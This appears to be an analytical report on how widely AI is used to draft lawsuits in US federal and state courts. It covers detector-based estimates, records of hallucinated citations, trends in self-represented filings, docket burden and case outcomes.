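To compare the two percentages, researchers would need to run one calibrated method on both sets of complaints. Shah and Levy wrote in March that they had begun extending their analysis to state data. Running Pangram on state complaints under their rule would give both percentages the same detector and definition. The percentages still might not be comparable, because Pangram could miss more AI text in one court's style of complaint than in another's.

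ScoreMix is the more promising starting point for a comparison. The Stanford team could apply it to the 200 federal complaints from early 2026 and to county complaints from the same weeks. The federal complaints would need their own controls, and the team could use Shah and Levy's 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The team would also need enough federal filings with fake citations to check that AI-written text scores the same in federal court as in county court. To account for differences in the mix of cases and filers, it could report results for lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs separately and leave debt collection and mass litigation out of both sets.

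*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* offers a statistical method that court studies could follow. The researchers tested six detectors on four benchmark collections and on 30 sets of web pages from before capable language models existed. They measured error rates separately for English and other languages and for texts of different lengths, then estimated the detectors' errors and the prevalence of AI text together. They weighted the results for each group to match the whole population of pages. Their margins of error therefore include both sampling error and detector error. A court study could group complaints by whether the plaintiff had a lawyer, whether the complaint was a form, and how long it was.

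The same researchers list a clearly defined population as the first requirement for a valid estimate. RECAP doesn't meet it, but researchers could instead draw case numbers at random from the federal courts' own records and buy the complaints from PACER.

Each sample would need more than 200 complaints. If calibration leaves a margin of about 10 points on each estimate, as it did in the invented example for ScoreMix, the margin on the difference between two courts would be about 14 points. That is just small enough to confirm the 17-point gap between 18 and 35 percent. With 800 complaints from each side, the margin would fall to about 7 points, provided that uncertainty in the benchmark didn't add much.

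## Whether AI drafting comes mainly from people without lawyers

In Santa Clara County, complaints by people without lawyers are about twice as likely as lawyers' complaints to show signs of AI. Lawyers probably still file most of the county's AI-assisted complaints, because they file most complaints.

In the federal study, Shah and Levy call the rise in self-representation "a plaintiff story" because almost all the additional pro se cases came from people who chose to sue. The Stanford study found the highest rate of apparent AI drafting among people without lawyers, at 72 percent in 2026, but about a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI.

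Both findings can be true. AI changes filing counts only when it affects whether someone sues or whether that person hires a lawyer. Lawyers could have gone from never using AI to using it on a third of their complaints without changing the federal filing counts, if they would have filed those complaints anyway.

Shah and Levy found that docket entries per case rose even when both sides had lawyers, and they suggest that lawyers' use of language models could explain the increase. They also point out that AI may lead lawyers to write more by saving them time on other work, even when it does none of the drafting, and a detector would not pick up that effect.

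### Rates and volumes in Santa Clara

The overall share of complaints with signs of AI is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by how many complaints each group files. If self-represented people file a fraction *s* of the complaints, then

overall share = 72 × *s* + 33 × (1 − *s*)

and therefore

*s* = (overall share − 33) ÷ (72 − 33)

Stanford HAI says only that "more than a third" of all complaints showed signs of AI. If the share was 37 percent, then *s*, the share filed by self-represented people, is 4 ÷ 39, or about 10 percent. Of every 1,000 complaints, self-represented people would have filed 103, including 74 with signs of AI, and lawyers would have filed 897, including 296 with signs of AI.

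| Overall share with signs of AI | Self-represented complaints, per 1,000 | Self-represented complaints with signs of AI | Lawyers' complaints with signs of AI | Self-represented people's part of all complaints with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 51 | 37 | 313 | 11% |
| 37% | 103 | 74 | 296 | 20% |
| 40% | 179 | 129 | 271 | 32% |

In all three cases, lawyers account for at least two-thirds of the complaints with signs of AI. KQED's headline, that AI is drafting more lawsuits "especially for people without lawyers", is right about the rate but could easily mislead readers about the number of complaints.

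The exact split depends heavily on rounding. "About a third" of lawyers' complaints could mean 31 percent or 35 percent. With an overall share of 37 percent, a lawyers' rate of 31 percent would put self-represented people's part at 28 percent, while a rate of 35 percent would put it at 11 percent.

The conclusion that lawyers account for most of these complaints is much better supported. At the published rates, self-represented people would account for half only if the overall share was about 45 percent, and it seems unlikely that anyone would call that "more than a third".

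Detection errors probably don't reverse the conclusion either. Even if every self-represented complaint in the table were AI-assisted, those complaints would make up only 26 percent of the AI-assisted total in the middle row and 40 percent in the bottom row. If the method instead overstates lawyers' use, the true rate among lawyers would have to be below 16 percent, less than half the estimate, for self-represented people to account for most AI-assisted complaints in the bottom row.

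The method is more likely to understate lawyers' share of AI drafting than to overstate it. It probably misses more of lawyers' AI use than of self-represented people's, and it may mistake some self-represented people's own writing for AI.

Debt collection complaints could also raise lawyers' share of AI-assisted complaints if the Santa Clara rates exclude them, as the two-county figure does. There are many of these complaints, filed mostly by companies, which generally need a lawyer to sue. Lawyers' share would rise only if some of them were written with AI help rather than just produced from old templates.

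Court records show who signed a complaint, who isn't always the person who wrote it. The Vermont applicant who had Copilot write a petition and paid a freelance lawyer to review it would count as self-represented. A client might also give a lawyer an account of the dispute written by ChatGPT, and the lawyer might paste it into the complaint. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

### Courts where the balance could differ

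At Santa Clara's rates, self-represented people would account for most AI-assisted complaints in any court where they filed more than about 31 percent of all complaints. In the federal courts as a whole, they were bringing only 22.3 percent of civil cases by late fiscal year 2025, which would give them 39 percent of the AI-assisted complaints.

Some types of federal cases are well past the threshold. People without lawyers took part in about half of "other civil rights" cases even before AI. If they filed half of those complaints, they would account for 69 percent of the AI-assisted ones.

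But federal lawyers may use AI less than lawyers in Santa Clara do. If they used it half as often, self-represented people would account for 56 percent of AI-assisted federal complaints instead of 39 percent. So it's quite possible that lawyers file most of the AI-assisted complaints in Santa Clara and self-represented people file most of those in federal court.

### Why the federal study can't settle it

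Shah and Levy did not report how many of their flagged complaints came from people with lawyers and how many from people without. It should be possible to divide the sample this way, since *The New Pro Se* linked complaints by case number to the Federal Judicial Center's records of who had a lawyer. But the result would be very imprecise. If 20 of the 200 complaints from early 2026 came from people without lawyers and Pangram had flagged 10 of them, the 95 percent interval for the share flagged in that group would run from 30 to 70 percent.

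*The New Pro Se* can't settle the question either. It has thousands of self-represented complaints but none by lawyers to compare them with.

### Who gets caught with fake citations

Fake citations offer another way to compare the two groups, and here people without lawyers are in the majority. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists which party used AI in each decision, and several people have counted the American entries:

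- Pfefferkorn found 160 cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers in October 2025.
- UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the split at about 60 percent self-represented and 40 percent attorneys at the start of June 2026, when there were 1,058 American cases.
- Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, counted 885 self-represented entries and 587 involving lawyers on October 12, 2026, out of 1,492. About 20 involved neither, such as cases about expert witnesses.

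The self-represented share of the two groups' cases rose only from 58 to 60 percent in a year, while the number of cases grew more than fivefold. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 of the decisions worldwide involve licensed lawyers.

To learn which lawyers were getting caught, Pfefferkorn looked up the firm of each lawyer accused of submitting the errors. She used 114 American cases that involved lawyers or paralegals and had court orders from June 2023 to October 2025. Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 entries.

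| Size of firm | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–700 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Ninety percent were solo practices or small firms. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant in 31 percent, and the rest were in areas such as bankruptcy and family law. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and one of them was called out four times within 30 days.

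Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT, and some involved tools sold specifically to lawyers, such as Westlaw's and LexisNexis's. Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a solo or small-firm lawyer using ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff.

The firm sizes are hard to interpret without knowing how many small firms there are. Pfefferkorn says small and solo practices dominate the profession, so they would make up much of any list of firms. She also had to guess whether some lawyers practiced alone.

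### Why caught errors are a poor guide to AI use

A filing enters Charlotin's database only after several things have happened. Someone used AI, the AI invented something, nobody removed it before filing, and a court then discussed it in a decision that Charlotin found. For either group,

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing a fake × share of those that a court writes about and Charlotin finds

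A group can have many cases in Charlotin's database because it uses AI often, checks the output poorly, or has its mistakes noticed by courts more often. Charlotin doesn't claim to measure AI use, and says the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all AI use in filings, according to beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

The Santa Clara estimates give a rough idea of how much the other factors could matter. If self-represented people file 20 percent of AI-assisted complaints but account for 60 percent of hallucination cases, each of their AI-assisted filings is about six times as likely as a lawyer's to appear in the database. The multiple ranges from about 3 to more than 12 across the three rows of the Santa Clara table. Even this range is approximate, because it compares one county's complaints with filings of every kind from across the country.

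A difference of that size is plausible. Lawyers can look up a case in a paid research service, and they risk professional discipline if they don't. A person without legal training may not know that a chatbot can invent cases, or how to check that a case exists. Lawyers on the other side also have good reason to look up every citation in a self-represented plaintiff's brief. When a lawyer cites a fake case against someone without a lawyer, the opponent is less likely to catch it.

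Complaints cite few cases, so a complaint written entirely by a chatbot could count in the Stanford figures but would probably never produce a hallucination case.

Pfefferkorn's firm sizes have the same problem. Large firms rarely appear in the database, but that could be because they check AI output more carefully. Hicks cites a Law360 Pulse survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students hired for the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Large firms hire many of these students, so the firms' near-absence from the database is weak evidence that they avoid AI. But the survey didn't measure how many complaints the students or their firms drafted with AI.

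Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Vaquill's count of American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. Charlotin started the database only in April 2025, so part of that increase may reflect more thorough searching.

The worldwide quarterly total has recently been falling instead. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19 percent. Some recent decisions may be missing, but Charlotin attributes the drop largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, caught errors can fall while more people draft with AI, and anyone using the database to track AI use would then wrongly conclude that it was falling.

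The number of recorded cases is also tiny compared with the likely number of AI-assisted filings. Vaquill's 1,492 American cases accumulated over more than three years, while state courts alone receive over 12 million civil cases a year. If people used AI on the complaints in just 1 percent of those cases, that would be about 125,000 a year. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many hallucination cases, "all things considered".

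The errors that remain may be harder to catch. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The cases cited in such a brief are real, so checking that they exist doesn't catch these errors. Spotting a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case, and self-represented people don't have one.

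## Whether AI is adding lawsuits, and how many

In fiscal year 2025, self-represented people filed about 10,000 to 19,000 more federal cases than expected from past patterns, depending on the baseline used. AI probably contributed to that increase, but nobody has shown how many of those cases would not have been filed without it. State courts receive about fifty times as many civil cases, and nobody has produced a comparable range for them.

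### Drafting and added lawsuits

The share of complaints that are AI-assisted doesn't measure how many lawsuits AI has added, because some plaintiffs who used AI might have sued without it. Suppose a county court received 1,000 complaints in 2022, none of them AI-assisted, and that 35 percent of its complaints in 2026 are AI-assisted. If the court still receives 1,000 complaints, AI may have added none, because all 350 plaintiffs who used it might have sued anyway. If the court now receives 1,538, AI may account for all 538 additional complaints.

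The Stanford study's main figures are percentages of complaints with signs of AI, so they are evidence about how complaints are drafted. Stanford HAI warns that a wave of AI-generated cases could overwhelm courts, but the increase it reports is in that percentage, not in the number of complaints.

Shah and Levy have evidence on both questions because they counted filings and tested complaints for AI text. Jason Tashea, who directs technology and data work at the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), accepts that people are using AI to draft. He told Law360 Pulse that the important question is whether AI is driving lawsuits that would not otherwise have been filed, and that "no one has been able to answer that question." Cohen-Sasson told the same reporter that the rise "has to be something to do with the emergence of AI", although *The New Pro Se* itself says its models do not identify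 AI as the cause.

### Five facts and their other possible explanations

Shah and Levy infer a role for AI from five facts, each of which could have another explanation.

| Fact about federal courts | Another way to explain it |
|---|---|
| The pro se share stayed near 11% for two decades | The average hides a rise after the 2008 financial crisis |
| The share climbed after 2022 | Recovery from the pandemic, household debt or changes in federal policy |
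| "Simple" cases account for most of the climb | Poorer people bring more of these cases |
| Nearly every state saw an increase | Any nationwide change would have this effect |
| Recent complaints contain AI text | The same people would have sued anyway |

People now use chatbots for all kinds of writing, so AI text would appear in complaints whatever caused the rise in filings. An alternative explanation therefore only has to account for the other four facts.

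Georgetown Law points out that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. But in the Federal Judicial Center's database, that early rise only made up for a pandemic dip. The pro se share fell from 14.1 percent in fiscal year 2019 to 12.5 percent by 2021, and returned to 14.1 percent in 2022. It then rose to 14.9, 17.1 and 19.9 percent over the next three years. When Cohen-Sasson adjusted for the pandemic, the estimated acceleration after ChatGPT's release barely changed, from 0.729 to 0.727 percentage points per quarter.

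### Economic hardship

Household debt is a more serious alternative explanation. It reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, according to Georgetown Law, and more lower-income borrowers were falling behind on their payments. People in that position get sued and can't afford lawyers. Financial hardship could also explain why the rise was steeper in simple cases, since the people who bring patent and securities suits tend to be well off.

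Pro se filings have risen before, though the size of the earlier increase depends on the years chosen. Georgetown Law calculates from Shah and Levy's data that they rose by 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, while Tashea gives an increase of nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013. From 2022 to 2025, pro se filings rose by 86 percent.

The fall in the number of self-represented defendants is evidence against hardship as an explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because people in debt also sue, for example over a collector's conduct or a mistake in a credit report.

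Fee waivers provide a better test. Federal courts let plaintiffs who can't afford the filing fee apply to sue without paying it in advance. *The New Pro Se* found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 percent before ChatGPT to 35.9 percent afterward. Combining those rates with the study's filing counts shows who the additional plaintiffs were:

| Self-represented plaintiffs, average per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
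|---|---|---|---|
| With a fee waiver | 1,756 | 2,306 | +31% |
| Without a fee waiver | 2,396 | 4,117 | +72% |

About three-quarters of the increase came from people who paid the $405 filing fee. That is hard to reconcile with poverty driving the increase, but a household that can afford $405 may still be unable to pay a lawyer thousands of dollars.

The share of tort cases (claims for injury or other harm) with a self-represented plaintiff rose by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3.3 in contract cases. Injury lawyers usually take a percentage of the award instead of charging in advance, so a lack of money should be less of an obstacle to hiring one. A cheaper way to draft complaints could still help people whose claims these lawyers had turned down as too weak or too small.

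### Changes in federal policy

Georgetown Law also blames the federal government's cutbacks in enforcement in 2025. By October of that year, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People those agencies might have protected would then have to sue for themselves. A staff attorney at the federal court in Minnesota told the *New York Times* that filings by non-prisoners had risen by about 50 percent from around March 2025.

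The policy changes can explain at most about half of the rise in annual pro se filings since 2022. Annual filings had already risen by 9,156 between 2022 and 2024, and they rose by another 10,012 in 2025. The policy changes' actual contribution must be smaller than half, because fiscal year 2025 began almost four months before the new administration took office.

Immigration enforcement is another possible explanation, because lawsuits over it have risen sharply. TRAC's *Surge in Immigration Lawsuits Hits Record High in 2026* (2026) counted 945 federal immigration suits in March 2025 and 9,911 in March 2026. Almost all of the growth came from detainees' habeas corpus petitions, which rose from 105 to 9,059. The category that includes suits over delayed applications, like those in Vermont, fell from 807 to 792.

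Most of these petitions came too late to affect the federal study's annual figures. TRAC lists about 2,100 from March 2025 to the end of the fiscal year in September, and more than 31,000 in the next six months.

The headline pro se share probably leaves out habeas petitions, since U.S. Courts' *Table C-3* counts them as prisoner petitions. U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* for calendar year 2025 lists 6,449 more prisoner petitions than the table for the fiscal year ending in September, while the two counts of all other civil cases differ by only 3,904. The wave of habeas petitions in the last three months of 2025 therefore seems to have been counted almost entirely as prisoner petitions.

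*The New Pro Se* found that the share of immigration cases with a self-represented plaintiff fell by 3.7 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Immigration cases therefore explain little of the national rise up to 2025, though they do explain Vermont's figures. They could badly distort any 2026 update of the figures for simple cases, because that category may include detainees' petitions.

### Plaintiffs who would have hired a lawyer

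Some of the additional pro se plaintiffs may be people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and their suits would not add to the total. But lawyers' filings did not fall as pro se filings rose, so it seems less likely that many plaintiffs made this switch.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because lawyers file so many more cases that ordinary swings in their filings could easily hide a large shift toward people filing without a lawyer. Lawyers filed about 206,000 cases in fiscal year 2025. If all 18,280 of the pro se cases above the pre-AI average had come from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, lawyers would have lost only about 8 percent of their cases. Their filings rose by more than twice that many cases between 2022 and 2023 alone.

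The evidence is clearer that habitual litigants did not cause most of the rise. Cohen-Sasson checked whether each plaintiff's name had appeared earlier in his sample, which starts in fiscal year 2018. Among complaints not written on a court form, 79.4 percent of the AI-flagged ones came from first-time filers, compared with 70.2 percent of the others. Shah and Levy report that a preliminary analysis of last names suggests repeat filing played only a small part. But a person who would have hired a lawyer before AI also looks like a first-time filer in these records, so neither result distinguishes new lawsuits from those that would otherwise have been filed by a lawyer.

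None of these alternatives explains the whole rise. Hardship and the 2025 policy changes could together explain a substantial part of it, and if people are switching from lawyers to representing themselves, many of the additional pro se cases may not be additional lawsuits.

### A suggestive match between filings and AI text

Pro se filings above the old average and complaints flagged for AI text make up similar percentages of the federal docket. U.S. Courts' *Table C-13* lists 249,782 non-prisoner civil cases in fiscal year 2025, or 247,380 without Northern Florida. The excess in pro se filings that year was therefore

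(41,490 − 23,210) ÷ 247,380 ≈ 7.4 percent

of all cases. The table repeats the calculation for the two earlier years and adds a version with a different baseline, in which pro se cases would have stayed at 11 percent of each year's total.

| Year | Excess over the 2005–2022 average count | Excess over an 11% share | Complaints flagged for AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
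| 2025 | 7.4% | 5.8% | 10.5% |

The filing figures cover fiscal years, while the flagged shares cover calendar years. The percentages might look much like this if AI had caused nearly all the additional cases and few other plaintiffs had used it.

But most of the flagged complaints were probably not additional lawsuits. Shah and Levy tested complaints that came mainly from lawyers, while the excess consists of cases in which someone had no lawyer. If self-represented people wrote 5 percent of the 200 complaints in the 2025 sample, or 10, then lawyers wrote at least 11 of the 21 that Pangram flagged. A flagged complaint by a self-represented person isn't necessarily additional either, because people who would have sued anyway can use AI. More than 20,000 pro se cases a year reached federal court before chatbots existed.

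How closely the excess matches the flagged share also depends on the baseline. With the 11 percent baseline, the excess in 2025 is little more than half the flagged share. Three pairs of rising numbers would also look similar in many cases where there is no causal link.

The figures match less closely when the comparison is limited to self-represented plaintiffs. *The New Pro Se* reports that they filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, 2,271 more than before, so about 35 percent of their cases were additional. The share of their complaints flagged for AI-like wording rose by only 9.8 points. If AI wrote every additional complaint, the rate at which Cohen-Sasson's measure flags AI-written complaints can be at most about 28 points higher than the rate at which it flags others. A gap that small is possible for a simple measure of wording applied partly to court forms,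 but many of the additional plaintiffs may instead have drafted without AI. The two figures also cover somewhat different cases, since the test for AI-like wording was limited to civil rights and "other statutory" suits.

Santa Clara's figures for 2024 raise the same doubt. Self-represented people there apparently used AI on 19 percent of their cases. At that rate, about 6,000 federal pro se cases would have involved AI that year, but federal pro se filings were 8,268 above the old average. At least 2,300 of the additional cases would then have had some other cause or come from people whose AI use left no trace in the text.

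### How many federal cases

Applying the 18 percent flagged share to about 247,000 federal cases gives some 44,000 complaints a year with detectable AI text. The estimate assumes that:

- the rate from early 2026 holds for a full year, although it was rising quickly;
- the number of cases stays at its fiscal 2025 level;
- complaints in RECAP are typical of all non-prisoner complaints, although they underrepresent people without lawyers;
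- Pangram's false alarms and misses cancel out, although it probably misses more than it wrongly flags;
- every case opens with a complaint like those in the sample.

The last assumption is slightly wrong. When a defendant moves a case from state to federal court, the federal docket usually opens with a notice of removal. Shah and Levy's filter would have discarded most of these notices, but the 247,000 figure still includes the cases themselves.

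Sampling error alone gives a range of about 33,000 to 59,000 complaints. The choice of year matters much less, since using the 253,686 non-prisoner cases that U.S. Courts recorded in calendar year 2025 would raise the estimate to about 46,000. Most of the other problems would make the estimate too low.

These 44,000 complaints contain AI text, including lawyers' complaints with a single AI-written passage. Calculating the number of *added* lawsuits requires the filing counts and an estimate of how many pro se cases there would have been without AI.

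| Assumption about fiscal year 2025 without AI | Expected pro se cases | Additional cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as in 2022 | 22,322 | 19,168 |
| Same as the 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | 18,280 |
| 11% of all cases | 27,212 | 14,278 |
| 42% more than in 2022 | 31,697 | 9,793 |

The 42 percent in the bottom row is the increase that Georgetown Law calculated for 2008 to 2012. Even if the economy had pushed up pro se filings after 2022 as much as it did after the financial crisis, and in three years instead of four, almost 10,000 cases would remain unexplained, or about 4 percent of the federal civil docket.

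These counts don't measure how many lawsuits AI caused. Some of the plaintiffs may have represented themselves in suits they would otherwise have hired lawyers to file, and policy changes may have prompted others to sue. The counts also leave out any lawsuits that lawyers filed only because AI made them worth filing. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association, told Law360 that new AI companies can help injury lawyers take on smaller cases. Such cases would be new lawsuits, but they would look the same in the records as any other suit filed by a lawyer.

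### Why the Bay Area rate does not scale up

State courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023. Multiplying that by 35 percent would give a meaningless estimate of almost 4.4 million AI-assisted complaints a year, about a hundred times the federal figure.

The 35 percent figure comes from two Bay Area counties, out of more than 3,000 counties nationwide. It also excludes debt collection, which makes up a large and growing part of the 12.5 million cases. Many of the remaining cases are small claims and evictions, which often begin with a form that leaves little room for drafting. The national rate could be far lower than 35 percent, or higher if debt collectors have widely adopted AI.

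The docket is so large that an error of one percentage point changes the count by 125,000 complaints, or about half the non-prisoner civil cases that federal courts receive in a year.

### What state filing totals show

State civil filings are rising, but the growth looks different from that in federal court. According to Law360, the National Center for State Courts counted 11.3 million civil cases in 2022 and 12.5 million in 2023. Filings had dropped sharply at the start of the pandemic, so part of that increase was a recovery. In 2024, an 11 percent rise in contract cases drove further growth, according to the State Justice Institute.

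The latest figures, for 2025, are preliminary. In the states and territories that reported these categories to NCSC, contract filings rose from about 762,000 in 2021 to more than 1.3 million in 2025, and small claims rose from about 671,000 to nearly 1 million. Tort and real-property cases grew only modestly. NCSC attributes the growth to debt recovery and other financial disputes, and does not mention AI.

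Its researchers have given different accounts of AI's role. Diane Robinson told Law360 in 2025 that court administrators don't know for certain whether AI is adding cases. But she thought it might be, because contract cases were climbing while tort and real-estate cases were not, and nothing in the economy seemed to explain the difference. A year later, Tashea thought the economy could explain a good deal, citing rising consumer debt and defaults.

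AI is unlikely to have caused the jump in 2023, at least through drafting. The additional 1.2 million cases were nearly a tenth of that year's total, so AI would have had to write almost one in ten state complaints to account for all of them. Pangram flagged only 1 percent of the federal sample that year, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

AI could have played a larger part in the growth since then, but companies account for much of that growth. In Massachusetts, debt-collection cases rose 60 percent in two years, according to GBH News' *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60 in two years in Mass courts* (2026), and a consumer lawyer there said that large out-of-state firms file most such suits. Legal Newsline reports that debt collectors filed more than 182,000 claims in two Los Angeles-area counties in 2025, nearly 30 percent more than the year before. Lex Machina, the legal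 analytics company whose report provided those numbers, cites economic pressure as well as automation and AI.

An increase of nearly 30 percent means roughly 42,000 more suits in one year in those two counties, more than twice the national excess of pro se cases in federal court. If AI has made even a modest share of such suits worthwhile, debt collectors could be adding more lawsuits than self-represented people are. The main Stanford figures can't show whether this is happening, because they exclude debt collection.

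### The prediction of a larger effect in state courts

Shah and Levy predicted that AI's effect in state courts "is likely larger still". The Stanford study partly supports this prediction with respect to drafting. AI use has clearly reached state courts, and self-represented people in Santa Clara seem to use it for most of their complaints. But the two studies' percentages are not comparable, so it is still unclear whether state plaintiffs use AI more than federal plaintiffs do.

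The prediction about the number of lawsuits is untested. If AI added civil cases to state courts in the same proportion as the 7.4 percent excess in federal court, state courts would receive about 925,000 more a year. An increase that large would be hard to see in the national totals, which rose by more than that between 2022 and 2023 for reasons largely unrelated to AI drafting.

Shah and Levy's model also gives a reason to expect a smaller effect in some state courts. In the model, AI matters most where many people are undecided about hiring a lawyer, and in small claims court hardly anyone hires one. A fall in the value of a lawyer that would raise the share of plaintiffs suing alone from 30 to 41 percent would raise a 90 percent share only to about 94 percent. AI could still bring in people who would not have sued at all, but a small claims form was always less of an obstacle than a federal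 complaint.

Injury and property cases would be a better place to look, because bulk debt suits don't dominate those totals. *The New Pro Se* reports that the share of federal cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose by 5.2 percentage points for torts and 7.2 for real property. NCSC's state court totals for the same categories have grown only modestly, but they combine plaintiffs with and without lawyers, so a few thousand new self-represented plaintiffs could go unnoticed. State courts that record who has a lawyer could count self-represented plaintiffs for each year, starting before 2022, as the federal studies did.

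## Whether AI-drafted complaints burden courts and how they fare

By spring 2025, cases involving self-represented people were producing about two and a half times as many federal docket entries as before chatbots. The cases took no longer to finish and ended in much the same ways. These findings cover all self-represented cases, whether or not anyone used AI. *The New Pro Se* found that judges dismissed complaints with signs of AI more often than those without.

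### How to compare cases that have not finished

Recent cases with known outcomes are the ones that ended quickly. To show why this is a problem, Shah and Levy imagine a court where half the cases take 6 months and half take 18. Older cases average 12 months. Among cases filed in the last year, only the 6-month ones have ended, so the court seems to have become twice as fast.

Shah and Levy's solution is to give every case the same amount of time. Their data end on December 31, 2025. For a window of *W* days, they drop every case filed fewer than *W* days before that date and calculate

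share resolved = cases that ended within *W* days ÷ all remaining cases

The main window is 180 days, which includes cases filed up to early July 2025. A longer window would capture slower cases but exclude the newest ones, which are the most likely to involve AI. For example, a 365-day window contains no cases from 2025.

### The rise in docket entries

Shah and Levy counted the docket entries made in each case's first 180 days, using 46 million entries from the 54 district courts that publish complete docket feeds. Those courts handle about 80 percent of non-prisoner pro se cases.

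| Docket entries per case, first 180 days | Before AI | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro se cases | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Pro se cases, "simple" types | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Pro se cases, "complex" types | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Represented cases | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |

In the average court, total entries from pro se cases rose by 158 percent because there were more cases and more entries per case. If the number of entries per case had not changed, the total would have risen by about 87 percent. Simple cases account for almost nine-tenths of the additional entries.

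Shah and Levy report that the rise didn't begin until 2025, and the average increase over the whole period since late 2022 is only 64 percent. They attribute the delay to the time people take to adopt a new technology.

Activity rose in simple cases but hardly at all in complex ones, as we would expect if AI made drafting easier. This pattern also makes it less likely that clerks just started recording more events, because that should have affected complex cases too. But activity also rose 23 percent in represented cases, which suggests that part of the change has little to do with self-representation. Lawyers' use of AI could explain that rise, or something else could have made all litigation busier. Relative to represented cases, activity in pro se cases rose only about 12 percent.

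AI would also need to have had a large effect on the cases where people used it. Suppose people used it in 45 percent of pro se cases in 2025, about midway between Santa Clara's rates for 2024 and 2026. Each of those cases would need about 14 additional entries, nearly double its activity without AI, to explain the whole increase of 6.4 entries per case. That is possible for a litigant who can produce a motion in minutes, but nobody has compared the dockets of AI-assisted cases with those of other cases.

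### Whose entries, and how much work

Represented cases far outnumber pro se cases, so they probably added more docket entries. The table below multiplies Shah and Levy's entries per case by the number of non-prisoner cases, using the 2005–2022 average for the earlier count.

| | Entries before AI | Entries in fiscal 2025 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro se cases | 392,000 | 967,000 | 575,000 |
| Represented cases | 3,513,000 | 4,633,000 | 1,120,000 |

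On this estimate, only about a third of the added entries come from pro se cases. The estimate is rough because it is extrapolated from one quarter's activity in 54 districts to a full year nationwide. Still, it gives some support to Georgetown Law's objection to the federal study's blaming people without lawyers for the strain on courts.

However, an entry in a pro se case may take more of a judge's time. Courts screen some of these complaints for frivolousness and explain procedures that a lawyer would already know. If each pro se entry took about twice as much work as an entry in a represented case, the two groups would have added equal amounts of work. Entry counts don't measure this work, because a one-line scheduling notice and a forty-page motion each count once.

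One persistent litigant can create a lot of work for a court. In Minnesota, Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz ordered that any further filings from a litigant named Sauve would be "shredded without any additional notice", according to TechSpot. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes a suit in which Nippon Life Insurance alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman reopen a settled case and flood the court with frivolous filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT doesn't practice law.

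Shah and Levy worry most about the long run, because courts can't easily expand. Only Congress can create federal judgeships, and their number has grown little since 1990. Interim guidance also bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing that rule, sending more simple cases to magistrate judges, or even creating a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI.

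They also expect federal agencies to struggle, since AI lowers the cost of suing an agency but not the agency's cost of responding. They say the largest pro se increases came in civil rights, immigration and benefits appeals, which are disproportionately cases against the federal government. *The New Pro Se* supports only part of this. It found a large increase in civil rights cases, but the self-represented share fell in both immigration and Social Security cases, by 2.3 percentage points in the latter. Many civil rights suits are against cities, police officers or private employers rather than federal agencies.

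### Why unchanged durations are only partly reassuring

Shah and Levy found that pro se cases filed in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 were about as likely to end within 180 days as those filed from 2015 to 2019. The share that ended within that time dipped during the pandemic and then recovered. The general pattern is the same for cases ending within 90 and 365 days.

The share of cases ending early should have risen if judges were immediately dismissing large numbers of hopeless complaints, and fallen if courts were badly congested. Both could also be happening at once and offsetting each other.

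A court's workload can grow even if it closes the same share of its cases within 180 days. If it receives 87 percent more cases, then 87 percent more are still open 180 days after filing. Any resulting delay might appear only later in those cases. The 365-day results can't show it yet because they cover only cases filed before 2025, when docket activity jumped.

### How self-represented cases end

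Shah and Levy sorted the pro se cases that ended within 180 days by outcome:

| Outcome | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled or negotiated an end | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that the quality of cases has not detectably changed, because dismissals rose by only three points and losses fell. They had expected easier drafting to bring in weaker cases, since people with strong claims were more likely to sue anyway. Many more weak cases should have clearly raised both dismissals and losses.

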